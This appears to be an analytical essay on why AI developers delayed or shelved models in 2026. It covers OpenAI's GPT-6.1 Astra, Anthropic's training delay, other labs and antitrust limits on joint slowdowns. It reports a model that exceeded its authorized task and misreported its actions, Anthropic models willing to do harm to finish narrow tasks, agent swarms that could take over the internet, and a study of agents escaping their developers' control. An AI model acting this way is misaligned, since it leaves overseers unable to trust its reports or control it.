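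On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, explaining that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorized task and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

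Nearly every explanation fits this decision. Businesses don't want a programming agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI might have shelved the model to protect its sales. Florida was already suing the company, and ignoring a bad test result would have created strong evidence against it in a later lawsuit. OpenAI signed the White House accord the following day, which would have been an awkward time to release a model that had failed the company's own tests. OpenAI's safety staff may also have thought the model was unsafe. All of these were reasons to shelve the model, so the decision gives little idea of what OpenAI would do if its motives conflicted.

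The pause in August is better evidence of concern about safety itself, because hardly any customers would have noticed how OpenAI isolated its training systems. But the company had just been publicly embarrassed, and a second hack would have been far worse for its reputation and legal position.

### Anthropic changes course

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was still insisting its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, but only OpenAI was slowing down, so it is hard to argue that investors were demanding either course.

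By mid-September Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down and had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face hack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet. Anthropic had already known about the hack for weeks when it said it didn't need to slow down, so the hack alone doesn't explain the timing.

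In between, OpenAI paused some of its work, which made Anthropic look like the less cautious company. METR published an investigation of the hack on August 26. On August 31, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its own incidents reflected both poor security and two alignment problems: its models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Jacob Coxon resigned in protest on September 8. Any of these events could have influenced the company, and an outsider can't tell which did.

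In October, Anthropic said it admitted evaluators because it wanted to be accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety. Amodei's further reason was that nobody could verify a promise to slow down without people inside the company. He also asked governments to make rivals admit evaluators. A company that saw evaluators only as a selling point would have no reason to ask for this. The request suggests that Anthropic saw them partly as a burden, which it was willing to accept before its rivals did but wanted them to share.

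Along with the training delay in November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its software for detecting misuse, and limited internal use of one model until it had done more tests. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 days (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic is therefore willing to wait less than a quarter as long on its own as it would if its rivals had to wait too.

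If the next model would have raised Anthropic's $81 billion in yearly revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would still cost the company more than $900 million, not counting customers who switched to a rival. The company has continued smaller experiments, which Amodei expects to make up some but far from all of the lost time.

Customers are unlikely to have prompted the decision, because businesses plan around predictable releases and no large customer is known to have asked for a delay. Staff are a more plausible cause, given reports six days earlier that many employees feared their strongest models. METR's finding that Anthropic was accelerating had also embarrassed the company, which was calling for a slowdown. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the decision and said Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety.

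Amodei was more open than most executives about wanting to influence the law. He discussed the delay in an essay proposing legislation, and presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as evidence that it believed in the same principles. Democrats had just won control of the Senate, and calls for new restrictions on AI were growing. A developer that expects regulation can gain by helping to write it, especially if the rules resemble what it already does.

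This motive is compatible with sincere concern, since a company that truly feared its technology would also want a law. Some of what Amodei asked for would be inconvenient for Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports approvingly that Amodei opposed overriding most state laws and said that complying with AI rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. But a month earlier, critics had attacked a draft bill from Anthropic for overriding parts of state law and making it very hard for the government to block a model. Anthropic had changed its position under criticism, or at least changed how it described that position.

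Anthropic announced the six-week delay 11 days after its stock market debut, which raised $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. A company with that much new cash can more easily afford a delay than one about to ask investors for money.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it should cooperate least if business customers are the main reason developers cooperate. It did refuse to sign the EU's code, and it published no account of embedded evaluators in the months when Anthropic and OpenAI announced theirs. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists Meta alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants in a study of whether AI agents might escape control inside the companies that built them. Meta had no obvious sales to gain from joining. It may have wanted to learn what METR found, to avoid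 being the one large company left out, or to show regulators that voluntary checks were working.

xAI did not take part in that study. It has been more willing to cooperate with governments, agreeing to tests by CAISI in May 2026 and signing the safety chapter of the EU's code. Its owner, SpaceX, depends heavily on government contracts, so good relations with officials are worth more to it than approval from a nonprofit. Elon Musk, who controls both companies, has also warned about AI for years, which shows that a leader's stated concern doesn't reliably produce safety reports on time.

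Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba face different pressures. They publish the weights of many models, so outsiders can test those models without permission, though they can't see how the companies trained them or what the companies haven't released. Many foreign customers choose their models because they are cheap. At home, companies that offer chatbots to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, but these checks focus largely on content, including political content. DeepSeek, Alibaba and 15 other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but outsiders can't easily tell how well the companies have kept them.

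Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and has given outsiders the deepest access, which is what the optimistic view predicts. But people worried about AI safety founded the company, and it was publishing safety policies when it had hardly any revenue. There are too few developers, and they differ in too many ways, to separate the effect of customers from that of founders.

### Why developers say they cannot slow down alone

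Amodei considers a full halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. His "race to the top" also works best if Anthropic is in the lead. Calvin lists a similar comment from Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place". This argument justifies almost any amount of speed, since a company can always say it needs to stay ahead so that it can be careful later.

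The commercial argument is stronger. For example, two developers, each with $50 billion in yearly revenue, might be considering a three-month delay that would save each of them $2 billion in expected accident costs. A developer that delayed alone would lose $5 billion as customers switched to its rival, leaving it $3 billion worse off. If both delayed, customers would have no better alternative, so each developer would lose perhaps $500 million in postponed sales and come out $1.5 billion ahead. Each would therefore want to delay only if the other agreed to do the same.

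American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to hold back better products could easily count as one. Good intentions are a weak defense. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that it could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

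On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The claim looks weak if the subscribers have only public statements. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have had to offer more than similar behavior by competitors, because each company may have acted independently. The subscribers will probably still cite Amodei's and Altman's essays in their next filing, since both were published on November 30 and proposed limits on AI.

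Even a weak antitrust case can discourage companies from talking to one another, because successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses. If 40 million subscribers each proved that a slowdown had made their service worth $1 a month less for a year, the companies would owe $1.44 billion. Their lawyers will prefer that each company announce its own delays, avoid discussing dates with rivals and keep records of its separate reasons. That makes small, unilateral delays legally safer than a large joint one, although the joint one would do more to reduce risk.

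Amodei acknowledged before the suit that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said safety work does not have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for shared testing standards, which competitors in many industries set legally. It would give much less protection to an agreement on when to train or release a model.

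Competitors may legally lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Developers that want a joint slowdown therefore have a strong reason to ask Congress for one, which makes their support for regulation somewhat easier to believe. Asking Congress also lets them keep racing while they wait for it to act.

Antitrust law is a much weaker excuse for a developer to keep evaluators out. Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access under separate contracts, and neither needed the other's consent. A company can give an evaluator more access, narrow its redactions or publish a full report without making any agreement with a rival.
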